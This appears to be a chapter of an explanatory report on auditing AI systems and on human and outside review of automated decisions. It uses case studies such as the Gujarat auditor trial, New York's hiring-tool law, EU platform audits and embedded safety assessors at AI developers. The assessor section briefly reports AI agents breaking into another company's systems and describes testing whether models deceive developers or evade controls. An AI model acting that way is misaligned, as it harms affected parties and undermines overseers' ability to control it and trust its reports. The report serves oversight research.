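Operators can also game an audit by declaring a favourable mix of cases for the auditor to sample. In deVadoss's simulations, operators who could do this won certificates for 46 per cent of the systems that should have failed, compared with 0.2 per cent when they declared the true mix. A penalty that grew with the gap between the declared and real mixes removed nearly all of that advantage. Operators can also keep trying until a system passes. When a simulated regulator gave them a fresh test at each of 24 attempts, at least one unacceptable system passed in 23 per cent of the runs, even though each test was strict.

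An audit result can also go out of date. DeVadoss argues that it should apply to one frozen configuration, with a stated confidence level and an expiry date. The EU's AI Act instead requires a high-risk system to be assessed before it goes on the market and again after a substantial modification, but it sets no required confidence level. If the invented office installs version 3.2, last month's 299 clean cases are direct evidence only about version 3.1.

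### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even a perfect sample is no use if the auditor prefers not to report what is in it. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested what would happen if plants did not hire and pay their own auditors.

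The old system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and they could lose their certificate for false reports. But a plant typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the necessary measurements cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial. Some auditors evidently took no readings at all.

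The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of them, the researchers changed four things. They assigned the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. In what the researchers called back-checking, independent engineers returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

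Under the old system, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, and 73 per cent as just below it. Back-checks of the same plants found 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting better firms.

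The reformed plants also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). The worst polluters accounted for most of the drop, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The estimate depends on a few very dirty plants and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the highest readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

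The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so they could not isolate the effect of each one. Reported pollution did jump when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay itself had an effect. The researchers also thought some of the changes would fail alone. Central payment, for instance, achieves little if a plant can still choose a lenient auditor.

How far this scheme applies to AI depends on whether anyone can repeat the auditor's work. An engineer can take a second water sample from the same outlet ten days later. A second auditor can recheck payslips, so the invented office could copy the scheme almost unchanged. For a tool that ranks job applicants, there may be no agreed answer to check against, and a back-check could show only that the auditor's calculations were correct.

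### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 uses the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The employer or the software vendor chooses and pays the auditor, though the auditor must be independent. The city council passed the law in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers and employment agencies may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless they have given the required notices and made sure the tool has had a bias audit.

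The audit is narrow. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people in different categories of sex, race and ethnicity. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of these ratios, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the tool. The auditor may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, where small numbers make the ratios least reliable. The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool chose the right people, so a qualified applicant whom it wrongly rejected could not use it to show that her rejection was a mistake. Gaikwad and colleagues cite research which found that the regime established procedural compliance and left remedies to other mechanisms.

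Many employers do not seem to have got that far. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer ignored the law or has no such tool.

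In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's department had enforced the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), his office called enforcement "ineffective" and found problems in how the department handled complaints and inaccurate checks of compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that among 32 companies, the department had found one case of non-compliance and the Comptroller's team found 17 possible ones. Both teams looked at the same kind of evidence, so the review was in part a recheck of the department's work, though it came more than two years after enforcement began.

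Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department did little on its own initiative and has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Its reliance on complaints was always a weak point, because an applicant who never learns that software ranked her has no reason to complain about the software's audit.

City & State (2026) reports that a separate review by DiNapoli's office criticised the city government for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. Auditors cannot sample a tool's decisions if no one has listed it.

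### Platform audits in the European Union

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires much more of an auditor. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook and Google Search. At least once a year, each must pay for an independent audit of its compliance with the Act's due diligence duties, which include assessing the risks that its recommendation algorithms create. The audit also covers the platform's system for handling users' complaints. The Act forbids platforms to decide those complaints solely by automated means, so an auditor could check whether people really review the appeals, which a single banned user cannot do.

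The platform must give its auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The auditors then issue an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion is anything other than positive, they must recommend changes, and the platform has a month to adopt a report that says how it will carry them out or why it will not.

The platform still selects and pays the firm. The Act limits the resulting conflict of interest by barring the firm from selling the platform related services for a year before and after the audit, and from basing its fee on the result. A firm may audit the same platform for ten years in a row. The limit in Gujarat was three years, and it did not prevent false reports. Large audit firms have more reputation to lose than a small environmental consultancy, and the European Commission can inspect platforms itself. But nobody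 has to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' tests, and the Gujarat trial gives some reason to require it.

The Act requires the platform to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. The public version may omit confidential information and details that could endanger security or harm users. The Commission and the national regulator, which can fine the platform, receive the complete text with the reasons for each removal.

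### Outside assessors inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 the two leading American AI developers began letting outside auditors work inside their companies. These auditors examine the developer, not an operator such as a benefits office. They study whether a model might deceive its developers or evade their controls, often before anyone outside the company can use it.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access close to that of its own employees. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require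 redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

METR, an outside organisation, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, including passages withheld from the public. METR (2025) drew on unpublished documents, written answers and interviews with staff, and judged the redactions in one report justified on balance. METR (2026) read the full text of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's decisions about what to withhold. These reviews give readers an outside opinion on redactions they cannot check themselves.

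Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of three tiers. It reviews narrow questions and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic set for outside evaluators: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. It compared the arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave, while Anthropic selected METR and can presumably end the arrangement.

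OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will publish results but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to internal audit.

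Apollo has published its terms in the most detail, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

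| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | What outsiders may not see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Local Law 144 | Employer or vendor | Everything beyond the required summary | Employer |
| Article 37 of the Digital Services Act | Platform | Confidential or harmful details, which regulators still receive | Platform, within three months |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Narrow categories set in advance | METR, with no veto for Anthropic |
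| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Whatever Anthropic does not approve | Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Confidential information and unconfirmed remarks by staff | Apollo, though OpenAI may request a delay |

Critics of the OpenAI programme are more worried about access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company in many cases approves each member of the assessing teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet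 exist for such assessments, that assessors may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Employees can point out problems that an assessor would never have thought to test for, like the missing field for back pay in the benefits office example. If the company chooses which employees the assessor may talk to, it can steer the assessor away from a problem without redacting anything.

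Auditors also have little time. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit then investigated OpenAI on site for a total of six days. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than those of human researchers. Apollo has four months and a team of six. One claim it has to assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To rule out a rate of one attempt per million sessions with 95 per cent confidence, Apollo would need to find no attempts in about three million randomly drawn sessions, all judged correctly.

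## Reviewers: people, people using AI, and AI systems

Auditors work from samples of cases, but a claimant who asks for a review has only her own, and the outcome depends on who reviews it. The reviewer may be a caseworker who checks a flag before the payment stops, a manager who reconsiders the decision after a complaint, a tribunal member or another AI system. Independence from the operator matters, but an independent reviewer who cannot recognise the mistake will still confirm it.

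### Four conditions of a meaningful review

A reviewer can correct a wrong decision only with enough competence, information, time and authority. In the invented benefits office, a competent reviewer knows both the benefit rules and the system's weaknesses. A reviewer who never learned that the rules disregard back pay will read the claimant's bank statement and agree that she had too much money. The reviewer needs to see the evidence as well as the score, which for the woman with the doubled wage means the two identical filings or the payslips. She also needs time to read them. The office's log shows that the caseworker confirmed this flag after 21 seconds, which is enough time to read a score but probably not the evidence. Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to restart the payment without her manager holding it against her.

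Fully meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. For example, a senior official with unlimited power to reverse flags cannot help the back-pay claimant if the letter about her lump sum never reaches the official.

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a similar list but add that the overseer needs fitting intentions. This seems right, because a reviewer whose employer earns more from refusals, as the vendors in the Medicare pilot do, could meet all four conditions and still refuse too often.

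### What the law requires of a reviewer

Five sets of rules in Europe and the United States now include some standard for human review. Their requirements for the reviewer's authority overlap, but none sets a minimum time per case.

| Rule | Competence | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | Able to assess the decision | All the relevant data | Not mentioned | Can change the decision |
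| EU Platform Work Directive | Competence and training | Reviewer's access not specified | Enough staff for oversight | Can override, with protection from reprisals |
| California privacy rules | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Not mentioned | Can change the decision |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Training | Primary evidence, the system's limits and main factors | Not mentioned | Can approve, modify or override |
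| California SB 947 | Not mentioned | The system's own data or other supporting evidence | Not mentioned | Employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate |

The oldest of these is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

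Article 22 of the GDPR restricts certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an operator might try to avoid it by adding a person who clicks "confirm". Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the person must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

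The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant would have no way to get the score explained, since the lender could not explain it and the agency would not have to. By the same reasoning, the invented office's flag could itself count as the decision if the caseworker nearly always follows it. Also in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of several drivers was little more than symbolic.

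The Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for an explanation, speak to a contact person and request a review, and the platform must reply in writing with reasons. Platforms must also protect staff who oversee automated systems from dismissal or discipline for doing that job, since staff who expect to be punished for overriding a decision might be afraid to do so.

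### California and Colorado

From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must comply with the state privacy law's rules on automated decisions. Taft's *Reminder* (2026) sets out the test of "human involvement", which requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) explains that if a business meets this test, its system falls outside the rules. Otherwise, the business must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

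California therefore rewards businesses for reviewing decisions before they make them, and a person who receives a reviewed decision cannot appeal it under these rules. That is a fair exchange if the review was careful, but the person cannot easily find out whether it was.

Colorado's law starts on the same day but takes the opposite approach. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies whenever an AI output materially influences a decision about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or insurance. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the law still covers a company that has a person check each output. After an adverse outcome, the affected person can ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, must consider the available primary evidence, must understand the factors behind the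 output and must not default to that output.

The state's Department of Law added detail in rules it adopted on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text. If an employer sees an AI score before or while making a hiring decision, the rules presume that the score influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding had analysed substantial other information and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. These match the four conditions almost word for word, but they determine whether the law covers the decision, not what the later review requires. The statute does not mention time for that review.

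The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft that preceded the adopted text, describes the review the department had in mind. Under the draft, the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Upper management must not steer the reviewer. The company must keep timestamps and a written justification whether the reviewer upholds or reverses the decision.

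The draft also includes an example much like the case of the woman with back pay. A landlord's system declines to renew a tenant's lease because of past violations of the rental agreement, but it has no record that investigators cleared the tenant of some of them. Running the system again would not help, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence. In another example, a shop's system refuses someone a credit card because her credit score is too low, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the system worked as intended. If the score itself was wrong, the applicant would have to get it corrected separately and could then ask for a new decision.

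In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce called several provisions of the October draft operationally infeasible and asked for at least twelve months to comply. Companies can decline a review as commercially unreasonable, but they must support the refusal with specific evidence (National Law Review, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

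For now, nobody can enforce the Colorado law. Only the state's attorney general has that power, and the AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) describes an agreed order of 27 April that bars enforcement over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request to block the law. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make that request, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) cautions that it may not make it. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the attorney general's department also believes the law does not apply to state and local governments. On that view, if a county ran the invented benefits office, its claimants would have no right to this review.

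### Corroborating a dismissal

California's SB 947 applies from 1 July 2027 to employers that use automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff. An employer may not rely solely on such a system (National Law Review, 2026). If it relies "primarily" on one, a term the law does not define, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer cannot use an output that turns out to be inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Once someone shows that the employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

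Its wording became weaker in the legislature. An earlier version required a human reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the data that produced the output or with other relevant information. Suppose a faulty door reader logs a warehouse worker in an hour late every day, and the warehouse's system recommends dismissing him for lateness. A reviewer who compares the recommendation with the door records will find that they match, because both contain the same error.

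Successive versions of the bill's official summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), show that lawmakers also replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed account deactivation from the bill. An app driver who is not an employee therefore gets no human check under this law, though the EU directive would require a person to make the same decision.

### Experiments on human oversight

These laws are based on the assumption that a competent person with the right information will notice when an AI system is wrong. Researchers have tested that assumption many times and found that people often fail to notice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other available evidence against it.

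In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs from equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations, with help from a simulated AI system. Participants who had no AI advice, or advice without a racial preference, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants also favoured that group up to 90 per cent of the time. Each screener saw only a few recommendations, none obviously wrong, so this bias would be easier to find by auditing many decisions than by reviewing a single one.

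The effort of disagreeing also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 participants checked AI-generated annotations. Those who had to correct any annotation they marked as wrong accepted more wrong annotations than the others. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. An office that makes its caseworkers justify overrides but not confirmations is likely to get more confirmations. The Colorado draft avoids this by requiring a written justification for both.

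Training in the use of AI did not prevent doctors from being misled by wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025). All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of such training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the group with unaltered advice. In an earlier study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), experience made radiologists less vulnerable to wrong AI suggestions but did not fully protect them. Inexperienced radiologists assessed about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong.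 For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

Other evidence is more favourable to human review. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been more careful because they took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

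The most encouraging result comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault caused some scores to be miscalculated. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against other information.

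*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but they did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI. A caseworker is therefore most useful on cases where she has knowledge the model lacks, such as how to treat back pay, and least useful rechecking sums.

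Nearly all these studies concern people checking outputs that nobody has disputed. An appeal reviewer has an advantage, because the claimant has usually pointed to the supposed mistake. The laboratory results therefore apply more to the caseworker who confirmed 2,000 flags than to a reviewer who has a claimant's payslips to examine.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed systems, because agencies and vendors can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. He proposes requiring agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight.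 The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles, including treating people with dignity, giving reasons, slowing a process down and taking responsibility. A tribunal member who listens to a claimant can do some of these things even if she catches few mistakes. But a claimant who has lost 800 a month mainly needs a reviewer who can find the error.

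Green's proposal also works best before a system goes into use. Even a well-justified system makes mistakes, and someone has to hear the people affected. The two safeguards could support each other if the agency's evidence had to come from a test of its own reviewers. The office in the example could add 50 flags it knows are wrong to the caseworker's queue and count how many she rejects. If she rejects only five, the office should stop describing her as a safeguard.

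In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human, such as a reviewer, takes the blame despite having had little control over the failure. She compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the system's reputation instead of a driver. Her examples include the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where public accounts concentrated on the operators' errors and paid less attention to how the machines had presented the situation to them.

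In the invented office, the caseworker's name is on 400 wrong decisions. Courts usually hold the organisation to account, which keeps the legal burden off her but does not stop her manager from blaming her. The idea of the crumple zone does not excuse every reviewer, though. If she had the payslips, an hour and the power to reverse the flag, she would be partly responsible for the mistake. The four conditions can therefore separate responsibility from scapegoating, because an operator that withheld any of them has no grounds to blame the reviewer.

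### Hybrid adjudicators

In a hybrid adjudicator, an AI system and a person share the work of deciding challenges. Hybrid adjudicators differ in when the person sees the case.

In some arrangements, AI drafts the decision and a person signs it. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers private disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator that works this way. It was initially for construction disputes in which both sides agree to use it and to rely on documents alone. The system was built with material from more than 1,500 past construction awards. It summarises each side's claims, and the parties can correct the summary. It then weighs the evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and signs.

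Letting the parties correct the summary is a safeguard, because it would reveal an omission like the missing back pay before anyone decides. The arbitrator's signature is a weaker safeguard, because an arbitrator who starts from a complete, fluent draft is in much the same position as the CV screeners who started from a recommendation. How often arbitrators change the outcome, and how long they spend on a draft, would indicate whether they are deciding cases or just approving drafts. The parties here are also businesses that chose the procedure, whereas a benefits claimant has no choice.

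In other arrangements, AI decides and a person hears appeals, as California's privacy rules allow. The invented office's caseworker has 140 hours a month, which gives her 4.2 minutes per flag if she checks all 2,000. If she heard only the 200 appeals, she would have 42 minutes for each, enough to read payslips and telephone an employer. But no person would look at the cases of the 280 wrongly flagged people who do not appeal.

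A person can also decide first, with AI as a check. According to *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), the US Social Security Administration's Insight software checks draft rulings on disability benefits for about 30 kinds of possible error, such as a mismatch between a claimant's physical limits and the jobs she is expected to do under the ruling. The adjudicator has already formed a view, so the software cannot anchor her initial judgment. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this sequence among other designs with 199 participants. Designs that forced people to think for themselves, for instance by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, reduced overreliance, but participants liked those designs least.

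Colorado's adopted rules exclude most of these arrangements from its human review because AI "may not assist" in it. The statute's definition of the technology leaves out tools that only summarise, translate or organise information for a person, so a reviewer could probably still have software condense a long file. This is risky because a reviewer won't know to ask for the letter about the lump sum if the summary omits it.

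### The case for AI review

The obvious arguments for AI reviewers are speed and cost. An AI system could reconsider all 2,000 of the month's flags overnight, before the payments stopped, including those of people who never appealed. No affordable number of caseworkers could review that many overnight.

Human adjudicators vary a great deal, which strengthens the argument from consistency. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, in *Refugee Roulette* (2007), found that a Colombian asylum seeker in the Miami immigration court had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and 88 per cent before another.

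Language models do well at applying a clear rule to agreed facts. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case about a car accident that 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. *Judge AI* (2025), by the same researchers, repeated a different experiment with an older model, GPT-4o. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges had done the reverse. Whether that makes it a better judge depends on whether sympathy reflected something the law ought to consider. In both experiments the researchers supplied the facts, whereas benefits appeals often depend on facts not yet in the file.

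A model can also give different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three leading models of the time 500 questions from real lawsuits, 20 times each, with settings meant to make the answers repeatable. Depending on the model, the answer changed at least once for between a tenth and a half of the questions. Newer models may be more consistent, and an office can easily test this before it relies on one. But a perfectly consistent model could still refuse every back-pay claimant, so an office that values consistency should first check whether the answers are right.

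### When the reviewing model repeats the mistake

A second model is useful only if it gets different cases wrong. In the test of AI graders described earlier, models repeated another model's confident mistakes 96 per cent of the time, which suggests that we can't assume this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models made the most similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

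Suppose the invented office has a second model review all 2,000 flags, that model also gets 400 wrong, and a person looks at every case on which the two models disagree. The scenarios in the table differ only in how many of the first model's 400 mistakes the second one repeats.

| Share of wrong flags the second model also upholds | Wrong flags it disputes | Right flags it disputes | Cases sent to a person | Wrong flags nobody looks at |
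|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent (errors unrelated) | 320 | 320 | 640 | 80 |
| 50 per cent | 200 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| 96 per cent | 16 | 16 | 32 | 384 |

The second model is equally accurate in every row. In the last row, the review costs almost nothing but leaves nearly all the wrong decisions in place. The two models agree on more than 98 per cent of flags in that row, which a manager might mistake for proof that the system works.

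Buying the second model from a different company may not be enough, because some errors come from the data. Any model that uses the same wage register will receive the doubled wage. A reviewing system with a separate source, such as the claimant's payslips or bank records, would catch the error even if it ran on the same model. The office can estimate how often the two models share errors by giving the second model flags that appeals have proved wrong and counting how many it upholds.

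### Thirty seconds for each flag

Suppose the invented office's caseworker knows the benefit rules well and can override any flag without asking anyone, but the office expects her to deal with one every thirty seconds. At that pace, all 2,000 flags take her 16 hours and 40 minutes, a little over two working days.

She has full authority, and with a good screen thirty seconds might be enough to catch some errors. If the software showed the two identical wage filings side by side, she could spot the duplicate. She could not find the back pay in that time, because she would have to request a letter and read it. She also has little reason to try. Four flags in five are right, so she would be right 80 per cent of the time if she confirmed them all without reading, and the office's weekly totals would not distinguish her from a colleague who read every file.

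ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests. The doctors were competent and had full authority over the claims, but that made no difference to the patients.

Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the office's flag would probably count as an automated decision, because the caseworker draws so strongly on it. If Colorado's rules applied, the office could hardly show that she had the time reasonably necessary for her own review. California's three-part test looks easier to satisfy. She knows how to use the score and can change the result, so the dispute would be over whether anyone can "analyse" other relevant information in thirty seconds.

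The office could give her more time, but that would cost money. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, 2,000 flags need 500 hours a month, the work of three to four caseworkers. If the office cannot pay for them, it would do better to admit that the flags are automated decisions and use her time elsewhere. It could write to all 2,000 people before stopping any payment and ask what the system might have missed. If all 400 wrongly flagged people replied, along with the 80 rightly flagged people who would otherwise have appealed, she would have 17.5 minutes for each reply, with the payslips and the letter about the lump sum in front of her. Some of the 400 would not reply, and the office would still have to decide whether to stop their money.

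## Outside adjudicators: independence and the power to bind

The caseworker who hears appeals in the hypothetical benefits office works for the office that stopped the payments. Even if she has an hour for each case and all the payslips, her manager can move her to other duties or tell her that back pay is not a ground for appeal. The office cannot do either to an outside adjudicator such as a tribunal.

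### Five tests for an outside adjudicator

Jurisdiction is an adjudicator's authority to hear a case. If a statute gives a tribunal jurisdiction over decisions to stop benefits, the benefits office has to answer an appeal there even when it considers the matter closed. But the office can narrow or abolish an appeal that exists only under its own policy, and it will be most tempted to do so when it keeps losing.

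Like any reviewer, an adjudicator needs to see the record, but she usually has to get it from the organisation whose decision she is judging. She should also publish the standards she applies. If she applies only the operator's rules, she can find that the operator misread its policy on back pay, but not that the policy is unlawful.

Adjudicators have to be paid, but their independence is at risk when their pay depends on who wins or on who hires them again, as it did for the auditors in Gujarat. If a ruling doesn't bind the operator, the operator can ignore it.

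The main kinds of adjudicator differ on all five tests, and an adjudicator can be independent without having the power to make anyone obey.

| Adjudicator | Who decides whether it hears a case | Access to the record | Standards | Who pays | Do rulings bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | The law | Can order either side to produce documents | The law | The state and the parties | Yes, and the state enforces them |
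| Benefits tribunal | The law | The agency must send its file | Benefits law | Mostly the state | Yes |
| Regulator's complaint procedure | The regulator, within the law | Can demand documents | The statute it enforces | Mostly the state | Its orders do, but it need not issue one in every case |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The board, under a charter Meta adopted | What Meta supplies | Meta's rules and human rights norms | A trust that Meta funds | On individual posts, because Meta promised |
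| Certified body under the EU's Digital Services Act | The law, though platforms dispute its limits | What the platform sends or the public can see | Mainly the platform's rules | The platform | No |

Courts do best on nearly every test, but few people will hire a lawyer to recover a photograph or a month's benefit of 800. Tribunals are cheaper and still bind the agency, but they are slow. According to the British government's *Tribunal statistics quarterly January to March 2026* (2026), tribunals received 461,000 cases in 2025/26 and disposed of 319,000. Average case lengths rose in the social security, employment and immigration tribunals.

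Regulators can demand records that no claimant could obtain. A data protection authority could make the invented office hand over its wage data and correct how it handles duplicates. But it might treat the woman's complaint as a sign of a wider problem and leave the tribunal to decide about her 800.

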